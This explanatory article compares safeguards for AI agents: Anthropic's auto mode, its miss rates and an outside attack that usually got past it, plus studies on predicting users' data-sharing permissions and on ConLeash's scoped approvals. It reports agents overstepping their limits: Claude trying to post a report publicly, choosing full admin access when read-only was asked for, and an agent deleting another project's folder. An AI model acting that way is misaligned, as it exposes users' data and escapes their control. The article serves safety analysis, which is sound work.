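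Anthropic gives examples from its own staff's work. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt. In another case, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

In auto mode, the program is meant never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. This rule is stricter than an ordinary filter, but weaker than Lockdown Mode's blocks because it works only if the program detects the leak.

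Anthropic warned at launch that auto mode may allow a risky action when the user's intention is ambiguous or when Claude knows too little about its environment. When the company compared auto mode with human reviewers, auto mode missed 11% of dangerous commands. After changes that followed Apollo Research's tests, it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but began to miss about 2% of those it had caught. In August, Willison (2026) described an outside researcher's report of an attack that usually got past auto mode. In a few of the researcher's runs, auto mode also blocked Claude's attempt to clean up.

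Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he wants more independent evidence that it stops prompt injection. He has more trust in a sandbox, a closed environment that uses fixed rules to restrict file access and network connections. He took the same position when auto mode first appeared.

Anthropic compared auto mode with human reviewers only in Claude Code, not in the other Claude apps. People in Yan's experiment judged plain-language prompts about everyday tasks much better than Anthropic's testers judged commands. The two studies differ in many ways, but auto mode's advantage over a person may be much smaller for email and shopping than for code.

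Auto mode has modest running costs. Anthropic says that it uses more of a customer's allowance than the other modes in Claude's browser extension, while in Claude Code the company has stopped charging its main subscribers for the check. Auto mode can also block harmless actions. Users still have to recognise high-stakes changes to live systems, which Anthropic advises them to review themselves.

### Predicting what a user would allow

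Auto mode checks whether an action is dangerous in general, but people also differ in what they are willing to share. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tried to predict those preferences. They asked 205 Americans to train an imaginary assistant. For tasks such as booking travel or retrieving tax details, participants chose one of four permissions for sharing each piece of data: always, this time, not this time or never. A quarter of the permission questions included data that the task didn't need.

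Participants found this difficult, although every question included a warning that the assistant might collect too much. All but 3% shared unnecessary data at least once. When they mistakenly believed an item was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. They also withheld data the task needed, including passport information in 54% of cases.

The researchers then built a predictor from a language model. It used each participant's earlier answers, some personal details and the decisions of people with similar preferences. Its predictions matched 85.1% of the participants' decisions. A program that shared everything would have matched 69.3%, because participants allowed that proportion of the requests. Without the earlier answers, the predictor matched only 66.9%, so a new user would have to answer some questions before it became useful.

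Even with those answers, it would have shared about 15% of the items that participants had said never to share. It did better when it acted only on high-confidence predictions, reaching 94.4%, but these covered about a quarter of the requests, and the user would have to decide the rest.

The predictor was least accurate on some of the most sensitive data.

| Type of data | Predictions that matched the participant's decision |
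|---|---|
| Hobbies and interests | 100% |
| Travel destination | 95.5% |
| Driver's licence number | 71.4% |
| Employment details | 63.6% |
| Personal identification numbers | 61.9% |
| Payment method details | 59.1% |

When the predictor made errors on payment details and identification numbers, it mostly refused to share data that the participant would have shared. Such mistakes inconvenience the user but don't leak anything. With employment details, it also approved 28.6% of the requests that participants would have refused, which is a more dangerous mistake.

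These figures probably overstate how well the predictor works. Wu and colleagues tested it only on "always" and "never" answers, leaving out cases where people wanted the assistant to ask again. More importantly, the predictor counts as correct when it agrees with the user, even if the user was wrong to share the data, so it would learn to repeat the oversharing the study found. Wu and colleagues propose letting users decide uncertain cases and withdraw permissions later.

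### Broader permissions with boundaries

A different approach is to improve the choices in the prompt. Many agents offer "Allow once" or "Always allow" for a whole tool. A user who chooses "Always allow" so that the agent can search for a price list also lets it search every other folder the tool can reach.

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and offers the user narrower choices. For the price list, it could let the user allow searches of a single file or of the whole sales folder. The agent can then work within that limit without asking, and ConLeash asks the user again if the agent tries to go beyond it. Users can also write rules in ordinary language, such as a ban on sending files from a certain folder to outsiders, and later approvals don't override these rules.

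In a study with 16 people, participants chose "Always allow" with limits in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, and the unlimited version in 13.3% of their decisions with ordinary prompts. The limits they had set let ConLeash approve 41.9% of the agent's actions without asking. Each participant also wrote three rules. ConLeash enforced 45 of the 48, but it couldn't interpret some vague ones, such as "don't touch my photos".

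Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. That is encouraging, but they came from university mailing lists and LinkedIn, most used AI agents at least weekly, and a researcher supervised each session. The main behavioral results also cover how people granted permission, not how often they stopped an action that went too far. Yan's participants often approved requests that their own rules had forbidden. ConLeash would have blocked those requests, which protects people who approve a request too hastily but is a nuisance if they have changed their minds.

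Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. By their definition, the agents crossed a boundary 291 times. ConLeash detected 278 of these crossings and auto mode stopped 6. In one session, an agent with permission to work on one project deleted a folder in another, and auto mode treated this as a routine file operation. The comparison favours ConLeash because auto mode doesn't check for boundary crossings, which aren't necessarily harmful. But it shows that a general safety check can miss something a particular user would care about.

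ConLeash applies its rules in a fixed way, but a language model first classifies each action, for example by how sensitive the data is. If the model misclassifies a file, ConLeash may apply the wrong rule. Classification also took 4.69 seconds per action, which would add more than a minute to a task with 15 actions.

### Control, hidden errors and the choice of mode

A permission prompt gives little control to someone who approves it without reading. Limiting an agent to one folder can express a preference that dozens of approvals would not, though people who want to make their own decisions may resent having software make them. The loss of useful functions is a stronger objection. Lockdown Mode can't offer live browsing and also guarantee that browsing leaks nothing, so people who mainly want an agent to act on the web must accept some of the risk or give up that use.

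Automated checks also make mistakes that users can't see. If auto mode wrongly approves a command, no prompt appears. Manual approval at least shows the command once, though most of Anthropic's testers approved it anyway. More seriously, an attack that gets past a shared check could work against everyone who relies on it. A fixed limit behind the check can contain the damage. For example, an agent in a sandbox without access to the user's bank statements can't leak them, even if the check fails.

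Choosing between these protections is itself a security decision. Anthropic's browser extension lets users approve actions manually, use auto mode, or skip all approvals. Anthropic advises people to skip approvals only if they "completely trust every action, connector, file, app" and anything else involved, and few people could honestly say they do. A company can reduce the problem by making a protective mode the default, as Anthropic has done in most of its apps. The default matters most for people who never open the menu, including those who don't realise they are likely targets.

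### Questions only the user can answer

A company can find out for itself which routes could carry data out and how often its checks fail, so it has no good reason to ask users. It knows much less about what the data means to users. Wu and colleagues found that people disagreed most about sharing items such as account credentials, employment details and travel plans, so an average preference is a poor guide to what any one person wants.

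Software might detect a passport scan in a folder called "Thailand 2024" and treat the folder as sensitive, but it would have no basis for flagging a photograph of a child outside a new school. If the family has moved to get away from a violent relative, that photograph may be the most dangerous file on the computer. A parent knows this without understanding prompt injection, and can keep the agent out of the folder containing the photograph if the product offers that choice.
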